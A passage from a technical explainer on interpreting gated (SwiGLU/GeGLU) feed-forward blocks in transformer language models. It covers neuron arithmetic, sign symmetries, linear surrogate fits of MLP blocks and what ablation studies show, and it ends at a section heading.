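# Interpreting gated nonlinear computation in the feed-forward blocks of neural networks

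## What a gated feed-forward block computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into thousands of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. In most current models, each neuron multiplies two signals, a design called gating.

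Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Feed-forward blocks are a large part of that job because they contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Researchers who study gating in these blocks look for units that behave like gates, test whether the model's output depends on them, and trace what they connect to. This work starts from the arithmetic of one block, which can be written in a few lines.

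### The residual stream and the ungated block

At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token at that position. Every block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer in this way, with $h$ for the stream:

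$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since blocks only add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of every block's output, and one can ask of any single term what it contributed. (Strictly, each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, written $x$ below. The scale depends on the whole vector, so the contributions are additive only if one treats that scale as fixed.)

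The older, ungated kind of block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out constant offsets, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Here $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the vector and $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the result. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, each block expanded the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, giving 65,536 neurons across all layers. GELU acts separately on each number in the expanded vector. It is defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95) and moves negative ones towards zero (−1 becomes −0.16). ReLU, the function in the original transformer, sets every negative input to exactly zero. Without a nonlinear function between them,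 the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Neuron by neuron, the same block is a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x)\; w_{\text{down},i}$$

Each neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its up weight, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The dot product is large when $x$ points along the up weight. The neuron then applies GELU to the dot product, multiplies its down weight by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream.

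### Adding the gate

A gated block has a third matrix. In the SwiGLU version, now the most common,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. (SiLU also goes by the name Swish.) GeGLU is the same block with GELU in place of SiLU. Written as a sum over neurons, with $g_i = w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x$ and $u_i = w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x$,

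$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{down},i}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$$

A gated neuron has two reading weights and one writing weight, and its activation $a$ is a product. The projections are usually called *gate*, *up* and *down*, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), but *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) calls the up weight "in" and the down weight "out".

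An ungated neuron with ReLU can only ever add its down weight. A gated neuron can add it or subtract it, and there are four sign combinations to keep track of:

| Gate reading g | Up reading u | SiLU(g) | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds 5.28 times the down weight |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts 5.28 times the down weight |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds 0.54 times the down weight |
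| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts 0.54 times the down weight |

The lower two rows occur because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs. Its lowest value is about −0.28, near $g = -1.28$, and by $g = -5$ it has risen to −0.03. These small values can still produce large activations because they multiply $u$, which the equation doesn't limit. With $g = -1.28$ and $u = -20$, the activation is about 5.6, more than in the first row. Rounding the negative values to zero, as if SiLU were a smooth ReLU, would miss such activations.

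The third row seems to matter for at least one real neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used *GLUScope*, a tool that collects text examples separately for each sign combination, to examine neuron 31.9634 (layer 31, neuron 9634) of the open model OLMo-7B. Its down weight points towards the token "again". Contexts where "again" is a plausible next word, such as right after "once", appeared when $g$ and $u$ were both negative. These activations are small, so a list of the neuron's largest activations overall would have missed them. When $g$ was positive and $u$ negative, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no pattern in the remaining two combinations.

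There is also a redundancy in the weights. Flip the sign of a neuron's up weight and its down weight together, and nothing changes:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,(-u)\,(-w_{\text{down}}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{down}}$$

The neuron in the first row would then have an activation of −5.28 and write exactly what it wrote before. So the claim "this neuron activates positively on French text" depends partly on an arbitrary choice of sign, unless it also gives the direction of the down weight. The gate weight's sign cannot be flipped in this way, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(-g) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) - g$, which is a different function of the input.

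The symmetry matters for any measurement made on the weights. The usual one is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; for (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.71. Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always have a cosine near 0, so even a value of 0.2 can be meaningful. When a neuron's up and down weights both change sign, the cosine between them stays the same, but the cosines between gate and down and between gate and up change sign. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, the sign of either of those two cosines alone therefore carries no information.

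### Where the multiplication came from

Before transformers, recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, used gates to control what stayed in memory. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) used gates in a network without recurrence. Their gated linear unit multiplies one linear transformation of the input by the sigmoid of another, $(XW+b)\otimes\sigma(XV+c)$. The sigmoid gate ranges from 0 to 1 and scales the other signal down. They wanted it to select which words or features are relevant for predicting the next word. They also chose this unit to help with training. Its derivative contains a term in which the gate multiplies the signal's gradient with no extra shrinking factor, so the gradient can pass through many layers without fading where the gates are open.

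On a benchmark of a billion words, with one graphics processor for each model, the gated network reached a perplexity of 38.1, against 39.8 for a comparable recurrent network. Perplexity is the standard score for language models, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct next token in the test text. A perplexity of 38 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 38 words.

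Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the multiplication into the transformer's feed-forward block and tried several functions for the gate. A gated block has three matrices and an ungated block has two, so he cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. After full training on a task of filling in missing text, the logarithm of perplexity was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU, 1.633 for GEGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Going from ReLU to GEGLU thus lowered perplexity from about 5.35 to 5.12.

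In the same experiment, the bilinear block, which multiplies the two readings with no nonlinear function, scored 1.648, so multiplication alone gave about two-thirds of the gain from ReLU to GEGLU. The sigmoid version, which most resembles a dimmer, scored 1.663, the worst of the multiplicative blocks. Each score comes from a single full-length run, but the gaps are larger than the spread Shazeer measured between repeated shorter runs (a standard deviation of 0.010 at most). *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found a similar advantage at equal size, with SwiGLU lowering final training-task loss from 1.865 to 1.806.

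Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Liu (2026) offers a little intuition in *MLP 1 -- Gating is good for polynomials*, a blog post that fits small networks to $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on. Gated networks did better than ungated ones at every power from 2 up. This makes sense because for large positive $g$ the activation is close to $g \cdot u$, a product of two readings, which an ungated neuron can only approximate by combining with others. Ungated networks with a squared activation function did about as well as gated ones, and sometimes better. The two kinds of neuron are exactly equivalent when the gated one uses ReLU as its gate function and has identical gate and up weights, since it then computes $\max(0,g)\cdot g$, which is ReLU squared.

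### What current models use

SwiGLU is now the most widely used gated variant. Of the twelve open models that Gerstner and Schütze analysed in 2025, ten use SwiGLU (from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families) and two use GeGLU (both Gemma-2 models). *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) also describes Llama and Mistral as using SwiGLU and Gemma as using GeGLU.

The bigger change since then is that the leading open models no longer have one feed-forward block per layer. In a mixture-of-experts model each layer has many smaller blocks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists thirteen entries for open-weight models on a public leaderboard in June 2026. Eleven are mixtures of experts, and the two exceptions are Google's own. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

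$$y = \sum_e R(x)_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

where $R(x)_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$, zero for the experts it leaves out. Inside each expert the arithmetic is the familiar one: *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives every expert a SwiGLU block and cites recent leading models as its precedent, and *ParGLU* (2026), which proposes gating only part of each expert, takes SwiGLU experts as the baseline to beat.

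*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of the strongest open models of that year, which also has SwiGLU experts. The model clamps the up signal to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10, so no activation can exceed about 100 in magnitude. The clamp on the up signal is symmetric, so it preserves the sign-flip symmetry. The model also widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them between layers, but each block's input and output are still vectors of the ordinary size, so the block equations hold as before.

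Some models use ungated feed-forward blocks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 128 experts per mixture layer, with six active for each token alongside two shared experts, and all of them use squared ReLU. Given the identity above, these experts are closer to gated ones than they look, though each neuron has only one reading weight to interpret.

Gemma-2 rescales a block's output once more before adding it to the stream, so the raw output differs from what is added. Gemma 4 also normalises both before and after its blocks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that summing the raw block outputs in Gemma-2 reproduced the stream with a median relative error of 0.94. Recording the outputs after the rescaling reduced the error to less than one part in ten million.

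### Neurons as memories, and why one neuron can mean several things

Geva and colleagues proposed the best-known interpretation of these equations before gating became widespread. They noticed that the ungated sum resembles a memory lookup, where each up weight is a key that matches some pattern in the text and each down weight is the value that the block retrieves when the key matches. To test whether keys match patterns, they sampled 160 neurons from a ReLU model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to describe what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while keys in upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

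The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking over the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the actual next token for the fragment that most activated the corresponding key. The tokens matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A block also usually combines many memories instead of retrieving one. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values.

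The picture is still in use; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum. For a gated neuron it needs repair in two places. The match can be negative, in which case the block subtracts the value. And there are two keys, with no fixed rule for how much each counts. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, define a neuron's effective reader as the gradient of its activation, that is, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. For an ungated neuron this always lies along the up weight. For a gated one the product rule gives

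$$\nabla a = \mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,u\;w_{\text{gate}} + \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\;w_{\text{up}}$$

At $g=2$, $u=3$ this is roughly $3.3\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.8\,w_{\text{up}}$. At $g=-1$, $u=-2$ it is $-0.14\,w_{\text{gate}} - 0.27\,w_{\text{up}}$, a different mixture with both signs reversed. The input determines which direction in the plane spanned by $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ matters, so a gated neuron has no single direction that it detects.

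The 3.6 patterns per key point to a more general difficulty: a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for those concepts. The popular explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Some researchers have responded by replacing neurons with other units, such as those of transcoders, which are wide sparse networks that imitate a block. But neurons aren't an arbitrary choice of unit, because the nonlinear function and the multiplication act on each one separately. Rotating the hidden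 vector would therefore change what the block computes, whereas the residual stream has no set of axes that is special in this way.

### Three things called a gate

Papers use the word "gate" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most literal kind of gate is the explicit gate, a multiplication built into the architecture. Reading a model's code shows whether it has explicit gates, but not whether any neuron ever switches off. If a neuron's gate reading stays between 3 and 5 on all ordinary text, SiLU returns 95% to 99% of it, and the neuron is simply a multiplier. SiLU also has no upper limit, so there is no fixed "on" level. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) is named for this property and contrasts SiLU with a gate function that peaks near $g = 0.88$ and closes again beyond it. Neurons can also switch without an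 explicit gate. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) rewrites the standard activation functions as an input times its own gate. ReLU and SiLU fit this form exactly, and GELU is within about 0.3% of $z\,\sigma(1.702\,z)$. Each neuron's signal in an ungated block is therefore also its own gate, and training can turn that into an implicit gate.

Some neurons are, in practice, either on or off. Showing this for a neuron takes a large sample of real text, on which its activations should fall into two separated groups with little in between. For ReLU, "off" means exactly zero, but SiLU and GELU require a choice of threshold, and the result can depend on that choice. One should also look at $g$ and $u$ separately, since $a$ can be near zero because the gate is shut or because $u$ is near zero. The architecture doesn't determine whether a neuron behaves this way. *Confidence-Adaptive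 SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes SiLU as the special case $\kappa = 1$ of $g\,\sigma(\kappa g)$, where a larger $\kappa$ makes the transition between closed and open sharper, and notes that current models normally keep it at 1. Training can still set the sharpness for each neuron, because multiplying its gate weight by $\kappa$ and dividing its up weight by $\kappa$ makes its activation exactly $g\,\sigma(\kappa g)\,u$.

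The most interesting claim about gating is that one unit controls whether other units matter. Mixture-of-experts routers, whose scores are also called gating, do this by design. For an ordinary neuron, the claim is empirical, and observing activations can't establish it because two neurons may rise and fall together due to a common cause. Testing whether a neuron G gates a neuron T requires an intervention. One can ablate T (replace its value with zero or an average) and measure how much the model's output changes, then repeat the measurement with G already ablated. If G enables T, ablating T should change the output much less in the second test than in the first. G can change T's activation only if it is in an earlier layer, because the neurons in a block all read the same $x$ in parallel.

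KL divergence is the usual measure of how much the output changes. It is $\sum_t p(t)\log\big(p(t)/q(t)\big)$, where $p$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the distribution after the intervention. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as probability moves away from tokens that $p$ favoured. For example, moving from 90/10 to 50/50 on two tokens gives 0.37.

An experiment in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how easily one could misjudge a neuron's importance. It tested all 64 combinations of six neurons behind a behaviour labelled "an + vowel" over 100 prompts, with all other feed-forward neurons in the six layers concerned ablated except a set that is always on. With none of the six neurons active, KL divergence from the original output was 4.56. Activating only neuron 11888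 of layer 14 reduced it to 0.68, and adding one neuron from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07, compared with 0.06 for all six. Yet removing neuron 11888 from the full set of six barely changed the prediction.

How much this neuron matters depends heavily on which others are present. The paper attributes this to "redundant voting", in which several neurons push towards the same output and any of a few combinations is enough. This explanation is more convincing than an enabling gate, because removing the others makes the neuron matter more, whereas removing an enabling gate would make it matter less. However, removing a gate that *suppresses* its target would also make the target matter more. Recording the target's activation during the test can separate these two explanations. If a suppressor works by holding its target's activation down, ablating it will raise that activation, whereas a redundant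 neuron can start to matter without any change in its activation.

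## Measuring where the nonlinearity matters

A large model has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons, so it helps to know which layers and which positions in the text to examine first. One way to find out is to replace a block with a single matrix and measure how much worse the model predicts. Where predictions barely worsen, any switching inside the block can have little effect on them. The method works for both gated and ungated blocks and requires no theory about what individual neurons do.

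### Fitting the replacement

Run the model on ordinary text and record, at each position $i$, the vector $x_i$ that the block reads and the vector $y_i$ that it writes. Then find the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (Wx_i+b)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The map $Wx+b$ is the block's linear surrogate. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the solution stable when some input directions barely vary. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each fit, with $\lambda = 0.01$. The last step is to replace the block with the surrogate, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and measure perplexity on fresh text.

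This fitting problem, called regularised least squares, has an exact solution, which training a linear layer step by step approximates poorly. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) compares the two on an early block of GPT-2. After 3,000 training steps the linear layer had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution had 0.95. (R² is the share of the output's variance that the surrogate reproduces on held-out text. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average output.) Stopping at 3,000 steps would therefore have made a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear. Training is slow because the inputs to GPT-2's blocks vary about 30 million times more in some directions than in others.

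The surrogate should predict only what the block adds to the residual stream, because most of the stream passes through a layer unchanged and can make the layer look almost linear. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) found a near-perfect linear relationship between the residual stream at one layer and at the next, with a similarity score of 0.99, but the score fell after the unchanged part was subtracted.

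*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "linear" in a different sense. Freezing every $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ at its value for a particular input turns a SwiGLU block into an exactly linear function that gives the right output for that input. This works for every SwiGLU block, but the matrix changes with the input, whereas a linear surrogate must use one matrix for all inputs.

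### Large residuals and large losses

There are two ways to score a surrogate. The nonlinear residual is the part of the block's output that it misses, $\rho(x) = y - (Wx+b)$. The per-token loss difference is

$$\delta = L_{\text{lin}} - L_{\text{full}}$$

where $L$ is the negative log probability of the correct next token, with the surrogate in place or with the full block. A positive $\delta$ means that the surrogate made the prediction worse. Averaging $\delta$ over a text gives the perplexity cost, because the new perplexity divided by the old one is $\exp(\text{mean }\delta)$. A cost of 2% is thus a mean $\delta$ of about 0.02.

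The residual is measured at the block's output, while $\delta$ is measured at the end of the model. Later layers may be insensitive to a large residual or highly sensitive to a small one. R² adds to this mismatch by giving the most weight to the outputs that vary most. Suppose a block writes two numbers, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1, and the surrogate predicts the first exactly but explains none of the variance in the second. Its R² is 100/101, or about 0.99, but substituting it for the block still breaks the model if the next layer depends mainly on the second number.

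In real models, R² can overstate or understate how well a surrogate preserves perplexity. In llama-160m, a small SwiGLU model, Whipp fitted a surrogate to the first block with an R² of 0.96, yet it added 76 to the model's perplexity. Adding a small term to that surrogate raised R² by 0.002 and cut the added perplexity to 43. The surrogate for GPT-2's first block had a lower R², 0.79, but added only 2.6. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the surrogates reproduced just 4% to 7% of the variance, and replacing the blocks added between 2.9 and 5.1.

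Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same problem in larger gated models. They kept only the most active neurons at each position and passed the result through a trained linear map. This simplified block changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, measured by KL divergence, but left much more of the output's variance unexplained. They trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence, which must have helped preserve the predictions. $\delta$ is the better guide for choosing where to look, but the residual is still useful for studying what kind of function the surrogate missed.

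### Which layers and positions need the full block

Balogh measured how much performance dropped when one block at a time was replaced in two GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a suite of open models made for research. All six have ungated GELU blocks. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 (+1.6%) | 23 (+12.3%) |
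| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 (+0.38%) | 31 (+3.7%) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 (+8.6%) | 2 (+117.9%) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 (+3.1%) | 6 (+28.6%) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 (+7.4%) | 2 (+31.7%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 (+1.9%) | 0 (+513%) |

Replacing layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B multiplies perplexity by about six, while replacing any one of nine middle layers raises it by less than 4%. Balogh skipped some layers in the three smaller Pythia models, and replacing those may raise perplexity by less or more than replacing the layers tested. The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out layer 0.

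A layer's cost is an average over positions that vary widely. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The 5% of positions with the highest $\delta$ therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.02, to the mean. Layers 2 to 15 of this model cost between 1.6% and 2.5% each, so those positions account for roughly the whole cost of layer 12. At the other positions, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

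Balogh then trained a classifier to decide, from the block's input, whether each position should get the surrogate or the full block. The classifier is a logistic regression, which divides the input space with one flat boundary (a hyperplane). This router sits in front of the block and is separate from the gates inside a SwiGLU neuron. In GPT-2, it sent between 25% and 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Yet its AUC was only 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

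These results are compatible because the effect of replacing a block is skewed, with most positions losing almost nothing, so even a bad router does little damage. If replacing a block everywhere makes the model 1.6% to 2.5% worse, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should make it about 0.6% to 1.0% worse. The AUC is also a strict measure here. Balogh set the threshold between the two classes at or below the median $\delta$, so the classifier had to separate many positions whose losses barely differ, and the AUC gave no extra weight to the positions where replacement does the most damage.

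The classifier seems to route positions better than chance. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium, it sent 35% of positions to the surrogate and perplexity fell by 0.10%, whereas random routing would probably have raised it by 0.6% to 0.9%. Balogh takes such falls as evidence that the full block overfits at some positions. But 0.10% is a tiny change, measured on 12,000 test tokens, and this was the best of 23 layers.

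### An explanation that failed on new text

The classifier's decisions correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the" or "of", with correlations between 0.18 and 0.62 depending on the layer. These correlations are not enough to conclude that only function words need nonlinear processing.

Balogh tested this by listing 221 tokens that seemed to require the full block in layer 12, each with at least ten occurrences in the first sample and a mean $\delta$ above 0.05. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still met the threshold, and for 40 the surrogate was now better than the block. The correlation between old and new values was 0.041, and on LAMBADA, a test set of fiction passages, it was −0.062. The mean $\delta$ for the token "side" fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

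Some of this collapse was to be expected. When a few positions have enormous values of $\delta$, just one of them can raise a token's average over ten occurrences enough to put it on the list. Choosing the tokens with the highest averages therefore favors those that had such a position by chance. However, in a separate regression, 13 features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, also explained little of the variance in $\delta$, at most 1.3% in the three layers tested.

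Balogh concludes that context determines where the nonlinearity matters. In layer 23, a classifier given only the contextual part of the input had an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.609 for the full input and 0.567 for the token's embedding alone. But another classifier, labelled "token type", reached 0.607, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the token is irrelevant. The negative result is more secure. A label that fits the text where it was found may fail on the next article, and checking it on new text takes very little effort.

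### Fine-tuning needs a control

Balogh also used surrogates to try to improve GPT-2 Medium. Balogh replaced the blocks in layers 10 to 13, fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and then trained a small gate in each of those layers to blend the surrogate with the nonlinear block. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell by 17.3%, from 22.98 to 19.00.

Fine-tuning the original model with the same amount of computation gave a gain of 14.8%. Most of the improvement came from extra training on Wikipedia, and the gated model's perplexity was only about 3% below the control's. A version that used only the surrogates in those layers gained 13.5%, less than the control, which does not support Balogh's claim that the original blocks were "actively harmful". A blend of two paths may be slightly better than either alone. The experiment covers one model, and the gated version's perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 19.7%.

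Whipp ran a similar control with a more lopsided result. A linear replacement for an early GPT-2 block, trained briefly on Wikipedia text, lowered the model's perplexity by 6.9 points relative to the untouched model. The original block, given the same training, lowered it by 20.7 points.

### Polynomial fits to the residual

The other use of a surrogate is to subtract it and study the residual. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) argues that smooth functions fail to fit feed-forward blocks because the blocks make on/off decisions. (This paper uses $\delta$ for the residual, while the earlier one uses it for the loss difference.) Balogh selected the 10% of positions with the largest residuals from 100,000 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Balogh then compressed the inputs to 50 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residual.

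In layer 9, polynomial fits never exceeded an R² of 0.06 on held-out positions. The abstract gives this figure as the ceiling for "highly nonlinear layers", but in layer 11 a polynomial of degree 4 reached 0.26. Layer 11 should count as highly nonlinear, since it has the largest average residual of the model's twelve layers. It also contains the clearest group of switch-like neurons that Balogh found. If switching were the reason polynomials fit poorly, the fit should be worst in layer 11, but it is better there than in layer 9.

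A poor fit can have causes other than switching. The experiment may have had too little data. A cubic in 50 variables has 23,425 terms if it includes every product, and there were only about 7,000 positions to fit them on. Omitting products of different variables would reduce the number of terms, but we would expect such products if neurons combine signals. The compression may also have removed something important, since a direction in which inputs vary little can still affect the block's output. Balogh repeated the cubic fit with 10 to 100 components and found no improvement, but tested only layer 9, and 100 is still a small part of the 768 dimensions. A sum of thousands of smooth curves can also be too complicated for a low-degree polynomial to fit, even if it contains no switch.

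To test whether several smooth functions were mixed together, Balogh sorted the layer 9 positions into clusters by five methods and fitted each cluster separately. The best R² was 0.021. Smooth fits generally failed, except at paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic reached an R² of 0.45.

A good fit wouldn't rule out switching either, because a smooth polynomial can describe the sum of many neurons well even if each has a hard off state, as ReLU neurons do. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best polynomial approximation to a gated or ungated block directly from its weights, assuming normally distributed inputs. For simple image classifiers with ReLU neurons, the approximations explained much of the variance and were accurate enough to construct altered images that fooled the original network.

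Whipp tried a narrower fit, adding 16 trainable products to the exact linear surrogate. Across 36 blocks in three models, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. Gains in the twelve SwiGLU blocks were not unusual, even though these blocks are built from multiplications. Each SwiGLU block has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron computes its own product. The result makes it unlikely that a handful of products dominates the residual, but it provides little evidence about whether thousands of small products contribute to it.

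### Measurements on gated models

For gated models, the closest equivalent to Balogh's measurements is Whipp's survey of llama-160m, where R² by block ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. The first and last blocks were mostly linear, and the middle ones were much less linear, except for block 3. The ungated models GPT-2 and Pythia-160m had similar ranges, 0.22 to 0.996 and 0.45 to 0.99, so explicit gates do not make a model's blocks unusually linear or nonlinear.

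Whipp and Balogh disagree about why GPT-2 and Pythia differ. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned, because the two models have the same size and activation function. Balogh points to the architecture. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer read the same input in parallel, which could leave more work for the feed-forward block. The models differ in both training and architecture, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Llama-160m counts against Balogh's explanation, because its blocks run in sequence, as in GPT-2, yet replacing its first feed-forward block nearly triples perplexity. A cleaner test would compare separate training runs of one architecture.

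Whipp's R² values from Wikipedia correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those from *Moby-Dick* and from a book of mathematical puzzles. A ranking of blocks by linearity therefore seems to carry over to new text, even though Balogh's ranking of tokens by loss did not.

Studies of larger gated models mostly replace attention and feed-forward blocks together, since they aim to make inference more efficient. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) uses exact linear fits on Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing eight attention blocks lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 69.8, while replacing eight whole layers lowered it to 59.3. The gap was nearly the same in Mistral-7B. The feed-forward blocks probably account for much of the difference, but a linear replacement for a whole layer also has to reproduce how the two blocks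 work in combination. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that R² in Mistral 7B rises steadily with depth, from 0.17 to 0.93. These values also seem to be for whole layers, and the pattern looks quite unlike llama-160m's.

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of Llama 2 7B by replacing consecutive layers with one matrix. The model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining. That percentage overstates the result, because the original model averaged only 45.3 on these tests and scored at or below chance on some of them.

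Replacing several blocks with surrogates can raise perplexity far more than the individual increases combined. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raises perplexity by between 1.6% and 2.5%, which would compound to between 21% and 34% across all twelve. When Balogh replaced all twelve at once, perplexity rose by 246%. *Variance Is Not Importance* found a similar failure after five replacements in sequence, which added 151 to perplexity while R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each surrogate changes the inputs to the layers after it, so their surrogates no longer fit the vectors they receive. A small increase from replacing one layer therefore shows only that the model can spare that layer's nonlinearity while the other layers keep theirs.

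## Reading a single gated neuron from its weights and activations

Linear surrogates narrow the search to certain layers, but each layer still has thousands of neurons. To find out what a neuron does, researchers look at its weights, which fix the directions it reads from and writes to, and at its activations on real text. Starting with the weights is faster. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of every neuron in a model in under a minute on one graphics card, while recording the activations of OLMo-7B for GLUScope took about five days.

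### Three cosines

A gated neuron has three weight vectors and therefore three cosines between them. The cosine between the up and down weights is the most informative, because it determines whether the neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads. The neuron adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the stream. If we ignore the rescaling between the stream and $x$, this changes the up reading from $u$ to

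$$u' = u\,\big[1 + \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot w_{\text{down}})\big]$$

Suppose the gate is open, so that $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is positive. If the up and down weights point in similar directions, the bracket is greater than 1 and $u$ grows in magnitude, whatever its sign. If they point in opposite directions, the bracket is less than 1 and $u$ shrinks, or changes sign if the write is large enough.

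The gate reading changes similarly, from $g$ to $g + \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_{\text{down}})$. The direction of the change depends on the sign of $u$, so only the size of the cosine between gate and down is informative. The size of the cosine between gate and up shows whether the neuron reads one direction twice or two different directions.

### Six classes, with a case of each

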